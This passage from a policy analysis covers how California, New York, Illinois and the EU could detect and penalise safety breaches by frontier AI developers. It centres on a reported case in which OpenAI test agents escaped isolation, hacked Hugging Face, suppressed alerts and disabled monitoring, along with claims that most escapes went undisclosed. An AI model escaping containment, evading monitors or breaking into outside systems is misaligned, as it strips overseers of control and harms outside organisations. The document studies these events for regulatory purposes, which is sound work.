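Large developers must also send California and New York summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The summaries are due every three months by default. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but New York's office has to agree to any change.

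### SB 53's definition, clause by clause

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law has four categories of critical safety incident. The next section covers California's separate lawsuit over the incident.

| Category in SB 53 | What fits | What is missing or disputed |
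|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | There was unauthorised access | The known target was another company's systems, and nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the listed dangers | The harm fell far short of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
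| Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | The agents went beyond the limits of their test | Nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents got past controls meant to isolate them | Whether they used deception, whether the test exempts them, and how much risk they showed |

The last category comes closest, but whether it applies depends on three phrases. One requires the model to have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. Getting past a technical barrier is not necessarily deception, but hiding the attempt from the developer's monitors would be.

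The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation, but it measured their cyber abilities and was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI, so the exemption arguably would not apply.

Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Officials could reasonably disagree about whether a break-in at one company shows a greater danger of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. The developer makes the initial judgement itself, and if it wants to avoid filing a report, it needs only one of the three phrases not to apply.

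The drafters seem to have intended a broader law at one stage. While the bill was before the legislature, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. The enacted text adds the conditions about injury and scale that excluded this attack.

New York's legislature passed a broader definition of a reportable incident before the state aligned its law with California's. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, developers would have had to report a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event also gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI did not ask its agents to attack Hugging Face, and its isolation controls failed, so the attack would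 have met both descriptions. OpenAI's lawyers could still have argued about the evidence of increased risk.

A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model gained access to an outside system without permission, during a test or in ordinary use, even if nobody was hurt. It would have covered the Hugging Face attack and the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. It might have missed the OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot in September, because anyone may use a public chatbot. The rule would therefore also need to require a report whenever a model gets out of its test environment. The California agency's November proposal takes this wider approach, with a 48-hour deadline for reporting a loss of control.

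The exemption for evaluations is still worth keeping for behaviour that stays inside the test. A developer might tempt a model to deceive it a thousand times a day to study how it behaves, and officials would learn little from a thousand reports. Once the behaviour affects someone outside the company, having begun as a test doesn't justify keeping it from the regulator.

### The cost of too many reports

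A broad definition of a reportable incident can make serious cases hard to find. Suppose six developers each run 10 million agent tasks a month, and in one task in 100,000 the agent does something nobody requested. If developers had to report every such case, the regulator would receive 600 reports a month. At four hours per report for reading and follow-up, that would occupy 15 full-time staff, and if three of the incidents were dangerous, staff would have to find them among 597 harmless ones. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* predicts that California's early choices, including how it sorts incident reports, will shape the state's management of AI risk for years.

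The regulator could base reporting requirements on an incident's consequences. A company would report immediately if a model reached an outside system, left its test environment or hurt someone. The company would log attempts that its safeguards stopped and send a quarterly count, with a short description of the most serious ones. If the number of blocked escapes rose from 20 to 200, officials could then ask for details without having to read a report on each one.

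Requiring companies to report the problems they find also gives them a reason to look less hard. A developer with excellent monitoring might file 30 reports a year while a careless rival files none, so a regulator that judged companies by their number of reports would punish the more careful developer.

Companies should therefore have a duty to look for incidents as well as report them. OpenAI asked California for something close to this on 22 August 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise confidential information. That would cover behaviour like that seen at Hugging Face. But the quoted passage is about monitoring, so legislators would still have to widen the definition of a reportable incident.

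Accounts of OpenAI's earlier position on SB 53 differ. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says the company had opposed the law. Engadget dates that opposition to 2024, before the bill existed. Diario TI points out that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom did not name the bill, and calls the company's request to strengthen the law a change of emphasis.

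### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal an incident that managers have decided not to report. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

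The employee may report the problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who has authority to investigate or correct it. The table applies these rules to Company A, whose outside assessor got 8 of the promised 20 days.

| Who speaks | What they disclose, and to whom | Do SB 53's own rules protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Manager of safety tests | The 8 days, to the attorney general | Yes, as a suspected breach of the company's framework |
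| The same manager | A catastrophic danger from an unreleased model, to the attorney general | Yes, even if the company has broken no rule |
| The same manager | Either matter, to a journalist or an outside evaluator | No |
| Sales engineer with no safety duties | The 8 days, to the attorney general | No, though California's general whistleblower law may protect them |
| Contractor who tests models | The 8 days, to the attorney general | No |

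SB 53 protects disclosures only to certain recipients, and the list has some odd gaps. It omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies send their incident reports there, whereas Illinois includes its own emergency agency. It also omits outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that it dismissed two employees over their contact with such evaluators, but even if it did, SB 53's own rules do not protect disclosures to evaluators.

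People who are covered have fairly strong protection. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can grant temporary relief while the case continues and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and share the reports each quarter with directors and officers, except those a report accuses.

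Critics of the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 object mainly to how few people qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version describes protection for "employees" in general who disclosed a critical risk or misstatements about how the company managed one. Even the Future of Privacy Forum's detailed guide, *California's SB 53*, describes the protection as covering "employees or contractors", although the enacted text covers neither contractors nor most employees.

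One argument for giving stronger protection only to staff who assess these risks is that they are more likely to recognise a real one. A company also has some interest in limiting how many staff can disclose its secrets. The general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report a suspected violation, but it does much less for someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule. The Hugging Face attack was reportedly outside the reporting duty. A network engineer who noticed strange traffic from a test might have been the best witness, but would have had the weaker protection.

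Even a well-protected employee may stay silent. If only five people know about a failed test, the company may be able to work out who reported it anonymously. Employees also cannot report a problem that nobody in the company has noticed, as was apparently the case at OpenAI in the days after the attack.

### Demanding documents

Documents can show what a company did even if nobody inside wants to talk. California's SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it gives state officials no specific power to demand them. The state's attorney general would have to use general investigative powers, or sue and seek the documents through the court.

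The European Commission gained stronger powers on 2 August 2026 and can demand information from providers of general-purpose models. It must state the purpose of each request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office can ask for technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

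In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, European Commission officials describe "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as their first tool of choice. They had held these talks for a year before August and planned to intensify them, keeping their formal powers for cases in which talks were not enough.

Informal talks are quicker than formal requests, and engineers may be more candid in them. But outsiders cannot tell what officials asked or whether two companies got the same questions. Christoph suggested sending formal requests to every signatory of the code at the start, to find gaps before they became accepted practice. He compared the choice with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of those rules taking effect. None of the early cases led to a fine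 in the first year, but platforms that had treated compliance as a formality began to take it more seriously.

A power to demand documents helps regulators find a breach only if they request the right ones. If officials asked Company A for its policy on outside testing, they would receive a framework that promises 20 days. To find the breach, they would have to ask for the same server logs and emails as the auditor in the earlier example. They are unlikely to do so unless they already suspect something, so they may need a tip from an employee to know what to request.

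The Hugging Face attack would have been even harder to find this way. If a regulator had asked OpenAI on 15 July for its records of serious incidents, the company could honestly have omitted the attack. Logs of the agents' network activity might have revealed it, but only to officials who knew to request them and could interpret an enormous file.

### Testing the model directly

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself if it cannot tell from the documents whether a company has complied, or if its scientific panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk. Christoph notes that the Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including source code.

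Testing by officials is the only one of the four sources that does not rely on the company or its staff to describe the model. In Company A's case, officials could repeat the biology test with all 40 novices and learn whether the success rate was below 25%. But a test shows what a model can do now, and many breaches concern a company's earlier conduct. Testing the model would not show how many days the assessor had in January, for example.

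Regulators may have trouble getting access to unreleased models. According to Diario TI, the systems involved in the Hugging Face attack included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The AI Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so a developer might dispute the Commission's right to examine a prototype used only in an American laboratory.

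Tests run by regulators also risk causing the kind of harm they are meant to assess. The July attack began during an evaluation of cyber abilities at a company with far more experience of such evaluations than any government office. An agency that repeated these tests would need containment at least as good as the developer's, and would have to report its own failures. It may be safer for officials to watch the company run the test on its own equipment, as long as the officials choose the tasks and keep a copy of the results.

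### Staff to read the reports and run the tests

Regulators need staff who can understand the evidence these methods produce. In May 2026, Christoph called the EU's AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and described the unit that supervises models with systemic risk as small. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

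The recommended staff of 160 is a reasonable size for the job, by a rough calculation. Each of the audits described earlier would take ten specialists three months, or 2.5 person-years. Auditing ten developers that thoroughly every year would take 25 person-years, about a sixth of the staff's time, and leave the rest for incident reports, dialogues and smaller companies. But the target date is 2030, and the total includes lawyers and policy officers as well as people able to evaluate a model. If a quarter of the staff were technical evaluators, there would be four for each of the ten developers.

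New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and lend technical expertise to other investigations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The firm doesn't say how many staff the unit will have, but lists its other priorities, including data privacy, digital scams and online safety. A small team could easily spend most of its time on those more frequent complaints.

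The attorney general has encouraged employees of AI companies to come forward. However, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so they would have to rely on New York's general employment law for protection.

Under the text published by the New York State Senate, companies' incident reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which "shall consider" passing them to the attorney general, so the new unit will not receive them directly. In California, the Office of Emergency Services similarly receives the reports and may pass them on, but only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. In Illinois, a company must report to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, so nobody has to decide whether the enforcers should see a report.

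California's emergency office has long experience with wildfires and earthquakes, and it has recruited at least one researcher who worked on the Carnegie report. SB 53 sets no minimum number of technical staff for the office or the attorney general. From 1 January 2027, the office is due to publish an annual summary of incidents, which will give the public some information about its caseload. But the summary must be anonymous and aggregated, and there may be very few incidents to report under the current definition.

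New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, but California's SB 53 includes no such charge. If an office with 20 specialists cost $8 million a year and six developers split the cost equally, each would pay about $1.3 million. That is less than 0.3% of revenue for the smallest company the charge could cover. California would have to pay for the same specialists from its state budget, which also funds other services such as firefighting.

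## Choosing penalties and remedies that change behaviour

A fine won't prevent the next breach if the company can treat it as a small business expense. Even a large fine doesn't fix an unsafe testing system, so a regulator may also need a court order or the power to take a model off the market.

### When a penalty outweighs the gain

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He treated offenders as people who weigh what they gain from an offence against the likely punishment. For a company that cares only about money, a penalty deters a breach when

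*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and penalise the company, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from the breach.

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion could gain $200 million by skipping a legally required test and releasing its model several weeks before a rival. If it skips the test, it has a 30% chance of being fined. A $1 million fine would have an expected cost of $0.3 million, leaving the company with an expected profit of $199.7 million. To cancel the gain, the fine would have to be about $667 million (200/0.3). A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion, or $360 million in expectation, so the company would do better to run the test.

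| Chance of a penalty | Expected cost of a $1 million fine | Expected cost of a 3% fine | Break-even fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.05 million | $60 million | $4 billion |
| 10% | $0.1 million | $120 million | $2 billion |
| 30% | $0.3 million | $360 million | $667 million |
| 60% | $0.6 million | $720 million | $333 million |

The 3% fine deters a company only if the chance of a penalty is above one in six. The $1 million fine never does, because a company certain to pay it would still keep $199 million.

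These results assume that skipping the test counts as one violation. If the law allowed $1 million per violation and a court counted each day the untested model was on sale, the penalty would reach $90 million after 90 days, or $27 million in expectation. If the court instead counted each of 1,000 business customers, the penalty would be $1 billion, or $300 million in expectation, which is enough to deter the company. How a court counts violations can therefore matter more than the maximum in the statute.

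In Becker's model, a regulator can make up for weak detection with a larger fine. But with a 5% chance of a penalty, the break-even fine is a tenth of the company's turnover, and a judge may refuse to impose that much for one missed test. Spending more on detection is then the only practical way to deter the breach.

### What the calculation leaves out

A penalty also damages a company's reputation. If the company in the example would lose $100 million in contracts once the breach became public, the break-even fine would fall from $667 million to $567 million. The regulator can increase the reputational damage at almost no cost by publishing its findings in full.

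The formula treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the people who skip a test may never be penalised for it. A manager whose bonus depends on the release date benefits straight away, while shareholders pay the fine years later. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI in a case about harm to ChatGPT users and also named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. PPC Land (2026) reported that the state was seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Personal liability makes managers more careful, but it may also lead them to keep risky decisions out of writing or leave them to junior staff. Personal liability works better if the safety framework already names the person who must approve a release.

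Many breaches are honest mistakes, made without weighing any gain beforehand, but penalties can still influence how much a company spends on preventing them. Suppose a second check on every test would cost $2 million and cut the chance of an accidental breach from 2% to 1%. With a 3% fine and a 30% chance of paying it, the check would save the company $3.6 million in expected penalties, more than it costs. With a $1 million fine, the check would save only $3,000, so the company would have little financial reason to add it.

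A small fine can weaken a rule, because people start to regard it as a price. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this at ten Israeli day-care centres in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting apparently decided they were now paying for the time. Companies differ from parents, but a board that would hesitate to break the law might approve a "$1 million compliance cost" without much discussion.

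### Maximum fines and who can seek them

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | Attorney general, through the courts |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general, through the courts |
| EU AI Act, for providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

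The European maximum is the only one of the three that grows with the company's turnover. The €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of a larger turnover exceeds it. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke its duties, gave misleading information, refused access to a model or ignored a request for corrective measures. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, so most fines should fall below the maximum. For the company in the example, a tenth of the maximum would be $120 million. With a 30% chance of paying it, the expected fine would be $36 million, and the company would gain by skipping the test.

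The two American maximums are too low to deter the company in the example unless a court finds a great many violations. In New York, ten violations would cost at most $28 million if the first counted as a first offence and the other nine as later ones. With a 30% chance of being penalised for all ten, the company's expected penalty would be $8.4 million.

Under SB 53, a large developer can be liable for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework. The act doesn't specify how to count violations. Company A, which gave its outside assessor 8 of the promised 20 days and passed off a major update as minor, broke its framework at least twice. Its published dates also implied that the assessor had full access for all 20 days, which might count as a false statement. That would make three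 violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million. If the attorney general could persuade a court to count each of the 12 missing days separately, the maximum for the short access alone would be $12 million.

Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, so if the attorney general decides not to, neither a rival nor an injured member of the public can do so. Other laws leave more room for private suits. According to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer-access law and its Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can ask for a court order under the Unfair Competition Law, but only public prosecutors can obtain its civil penalties.

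### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the same Unfair Competition Law in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta had announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed the company on the 30th. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later.

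California makes two claims but does not seek penalties under SB 53 in either. State officials had already concluded that the law did not require the Hugging Face attack to be reported.

The first claim is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to the allegations in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the company had assured people that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. Bonta says OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face.

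The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and people online.

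State courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends beyond traditional subjects like pollution and blocked roads. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld much of a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against the opioid manufacturer Johnson & Johnson. The California decision helps Bonta, but lead paint was still in homes when the court ruled. OpenAI can argue that it has fixed the faults behind the July attack, so the state will want to show that a danger remains.

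Several of the state's allegations concern events after July. One is about the agent that escaped its test environment on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). Bonta also cites OpenAI's own early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

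The complaint's most damaging allegation is that OpenAI told investigators its agents had slipped out of its control more than 80 times in tests, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public had heard of about a third of the cases.

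An agent that reached the internet during a test and did nothing there could count as a loss of control, as could one that broke into a government database, so the figure of 80 is not a count of successful attacks. The allegations include incidents involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI told reporters that it had not identified another incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. In reply, the state points to an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics (Detrow and Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The gap between the two counts would be strong evidence of deception if OpenAI had implied that its public list was complete, but much weaker evidence if the company had said it was publishing only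 the incidents that affected outsiders.

OpenAI denies stonewalling the investigation and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the company's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim.

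California is asking for orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants the company to return any money or property it obtained improperly, give up the profits from the alleged violations, and pay a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

If the court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be at most $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it instead counted one violation per defendant for each of the roughly 700 agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack, the maximum would be about $3.5 million. But California has won far more under the same law by counting deceptive statements. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation but counted each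 misleading brochure, advertisement and similar communication, and the appeals court upheld about 240,000 violations. Bonta could win a comparable sum only if the court found that OpenAI's safety claims were deceptive and counted them in a similar way.

The profits are harder to work out. OpenAI never released the internal research model that carried out most of the July attack, so no sales figures exist for it. The state would have to show how much OpenAI earned, or saved, by testing its models unsafely.

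The court orders could therefore matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told Myrow that a judge could make OpenAI improve its monitoring of agents and adopt other safeguards. A company that disobeys such an order could be held in contempt of court. But the judge would first have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring, and California's legislature has not yet set that kind of baseline standard. Vague terms such as "reasonable safeguards" would leave OpenAI and the state arguing about compliance for years.

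Ho suggested that the suit might also reveal more about what happened, because each side can demand the other's documents. Myrow, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley, cautioned that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Bonta could keep some of this benefit by refusing to settle unless OpenAI publishes a list of the incidents, with their dates and consequences.

### From advice to market withdrawal

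A regulator that can only issue fines is poorly equipped to deal with small breaches or immediate dangers. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a wider range of responses, arranged as a pyramid. At the base are advice and persuasion, which should resolve most cases. Above them are warnings, then civil and criminal penalties, and at the top is the loss of the licence to operate. Officials start near the base, move up if the company does not cooperate, and move back down when it does.

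The mild responses at the base of the pyramid work because of the severe ones at the top. A company has good reason to take advice from an official who could eventually close it, even if the official almost never does. If the harshest response is a $1 million fine, the company in the first example loses very little by ignoring the advice.

The table applies a version of the pyramid to Company A, from the mildest response to the most severe.

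| Response | Existing or attempted use | Conduct by Company A that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The Commission's compliance talks with developers | A security review accidentally cuts the assessor's time, and the company admits it |
| Written warning | A letter to OpenAI from 15 state attorneys general | The company refuses to extend the test |
| Correction order | The orders that California is seeking in court | It releases the model without completing the test |
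| Fine | The AI Act's 3% maximum | It disobeys the order, or hides the short access |
| Restriction or withdrawal | The Commission's power to ask for withdrawal or recall | Tests show that the model is dangerous, and the company keeps selling it |

The letter in the second row came from Republican attorneys general in August. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reported that they told OpenAI to preserve documents and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests, and warned that the company might have broken state and federal laws. Sending such a letter takes little time or money, and makes it harder for a company to claim later that it deleted its logs innocently, but the letter does not itself force the company to stop a test.

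One law gives the European Commission most of the powers in the pyramid. Before it asks a provider to act, it can open a structured dialogue. If the provider then offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding without new legislation. The Commission can also ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that fails to comply with such a request risks the 3% fine.

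SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a civil penalty, which helps explain why an attorney general who wanted to change how OpenAI tests its models would turn to an older law that lets a judge issue orders. Shutdown authority of the kind California's agency proposed in November would add the most severe sanction, but the state would still need an easy way to order smaller corrections.

Florida has sought a severe remedy against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, it asked a court to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Such an order would protect the public from inadequately tested models, but it would also halt safe projects. A narrower order could forbid cyber evaluations on any system connected to the internet until an outside assessor had checked how well it was isolated. OpenAI could then continue work that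 did not carry the same risk.

By Becker's formula, the pyramid fails to deter a company that knows its first breach will bring only advice, since the company can skip the test once and keep the $200 million. Taking back the profit helps, but it is not enough if the company has only a 30% chance of being caught, because a 70% chance of keeping $200 million is still an expected gain of $140 million. A regulator should therefore start with advice only when a breach is honest or minor, and fine a company for a deliberate breach even if it is the first.

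Escalating enforcement slowly is risky when the technology changes fast. Nearly four months passed between OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July and California's suit, and the suit may take years. A company that releases a new model every four months could be selling the next one before officials had escalated even once. Officials should therefore keep a record for each company rather than each model, so that a second breach leads to a stronger response even if it involves a different product. If a model poses an immediate danger, they should first order the company to contain it, then decide on a penalty.

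### Whether heavy penalties discourage candour

A company that expects a large fine may investigate less, write less down and tell the authorities less. California's suit against OpenAI lends this objection some support. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted that Bonta drew partly on incidents OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. On 16 September, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The state sued two months later, and a lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish only what the law requires.

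But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, so publishing less would not have protected it from that part of the case. Reuters reported that OpenAI and other developers had disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers found them. A company that discloses that late also loses the credit for coming forward and looks as if it had something to hide.

Regulators can reduce the conflict by fining a company less if it reports its own breach. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) shows that an authority can let offenders who come forward pay roughly what they would have expected to pay if they had stayed silent, without weakening deterrence.

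In the first example, a company that skips the test and stays silent expects to pay $360 million under the 3% fine. It will report itself if the reduced penalty for doing so is lower than that. The reduced penalty must also exceed $200 million, or the company could skip the test, confess and still profit. A penalty of $250 million satisfies both conditions. The table compares this with a $1 million fine that the regulator waives for companies that report themselves.

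| What the company does | Expected result with a $1.2 billion fine, reduced to $250 million for reporting | Expected result with a $1 million fine, waived for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the test | $0 | $0 |
| Skips it and stays silent | Loses $160 million | Gains $199.7 million |
| Skips it and reports itself | Loses $50 million | Gains $200 million |

With the large fine, the company's best choice is to run the test, and its second best is to admit that it did not. With the small fine, the waiver gives the company a reason to confess but none to run the test. Contrary to the objection, a regulator therefore needs a heavy penalty to make leniency useful.

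The regulator should reserve the full reduction for companies that report before they know of an investigation, and offer much less to those that cooperate later. Once a company learns that an employee has gone to the attorney general, its chance of a penalty may rise from 30% to 90%. It would then pay $250 million to avoid an expected penalty of $1.08 billion, and the regulator would be giving a large discount for information it was about to receive anyway.

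Environmental regulators have long reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, lets the agency waive the punitive part of a penalty if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

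The evidence on that policy is mixed. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that facilities that reported themselves and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that companies mostly used the policy to report fairly minor violations. This suggests that leniency helps a regulator learn about missed paperwork and faulty procedures, but that the regulator would still need auditors, whistleblowers and its own investigations to find the worst breaches.

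An AI regulator could adopt similar rules. A company that reported an honest mistake quickly, kept its logs and fixed the fault would pay no fine. A company that confessed to a deliberate breach would give up everything it gained from the breach and pay a reduced fine. Both would still have to compensate their victims in full.

The Hugging Face attack shows why such rules need careful wording. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have qualified under a rule that rewarded only companies that came forward before anyone else knew of an incident. A better rule would count the time to report from when a company learns, or should have learned, that its model was involved. The words "should have learned" are needed because a company could otherwise stay eligible for leniency by not monitoring its models. OpenAI admitted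 that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

A regulator's leniency also does not stop others from suing. The non-profit that sued OpenAI or an attorney general in another state could use a company's confession as evidence. A legislature could bar private plaintiffs from using incident reports in court, but the victims of an attack would then lose what may be the best evidence of how it happened. A narrower protection would cover only the report, so victims could still demand the logs and emails behind it.

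## Applying the rules equally across companies

Fines, inspections, lawsuits and discounts for reporting a breach early are fair only if they apply to every company on the same terms. Equal treatment is also practical, because a penalty that only one company faces leaves its rival free to lower its standards, as the payoff table in the first section showed.

### Coverage, breach and response

Unequal treatment can arise in three ways. A law may cover one developer but not another with an equally dangerous model. It may cover both but treat the same conduct as a breach by only one of them, as happened under the framework-compliance duty when Companies A and B each gave their assessor 8 days. Or the regulator may fine one developer and only send the other a letter for the same breach. Legislators decide whom the law covers and most of what counts as a breach, so a regulator fully controls only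 how it responds to a breach.

A regulator can treat companies equally without responding to each in the same way. Suppose it fines two companies $100 million each for skipping the same test, and each had a 30% chance of being fined.

| | Larger company | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $40 billion | $500 million |
| Gain from skipping the test | $200 million | $10 million |
| Expected fine | $30 million | $30 million |
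| Expected result | Gains $170 million | Loses $20 million |
| Fine as a share of revenue | 0.25% | 20% |

The fine deters the smaller company but not the larger one. A fine of 3% of revenue would do the opposite. The larger company would expect to pay $360 million, more than it gained, while the smaller one would expect to pay $4.5 million and keep the other $5.5 million of its gain. To deter both, the regulator has to estimate what each company gained.

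A company's size can justify a different fine or more time to file paperwork, but not weaker safeguards on an equally dangerous model, because the public faces the same danger whoever built it. A regulator can justify supervising a developer more closely if its model poses more risk because it is more capable or has more users. It can also justify responding more harshly to a company that has broken the rules before, provided that it looked for breaches at other companies just as hard. A company's nationality, political friends and popularity with the press do not justify different treatment.

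### Who falls inside the thresholds

A coverage threshold should identify the developers whose models could do the most harm. Legislators cannot measure potential harm directly, so they mostly use the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The American laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations and add a revenue test to exempt small companies.

| | Computing used in training | Yearly revenue |
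|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits) | More than 10^26 | Above $500 million |
| EU AI Act | 10^23 as a guide for basic duties; more than 10^25 for safety duties, or designation by the Commission | No test |

SB 53 requires any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations to publish a basic transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Those with revenue above $500 million must also produce a safety framework and summaries of risk from internal use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the law as covering only developers that meet both thresholds, which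 is narrower than the enacted text. The civil penalties, however, apply only to the larger developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under it, although the attorney general might try to use the Unfair Competition Law instead.

The table below applies the tests to five hypothetical developers. New York's text closely follows California's, so the results there should be much the same.

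| Developer | Training operations | Revenue last year | California | Illinois audits | EU safety duties |
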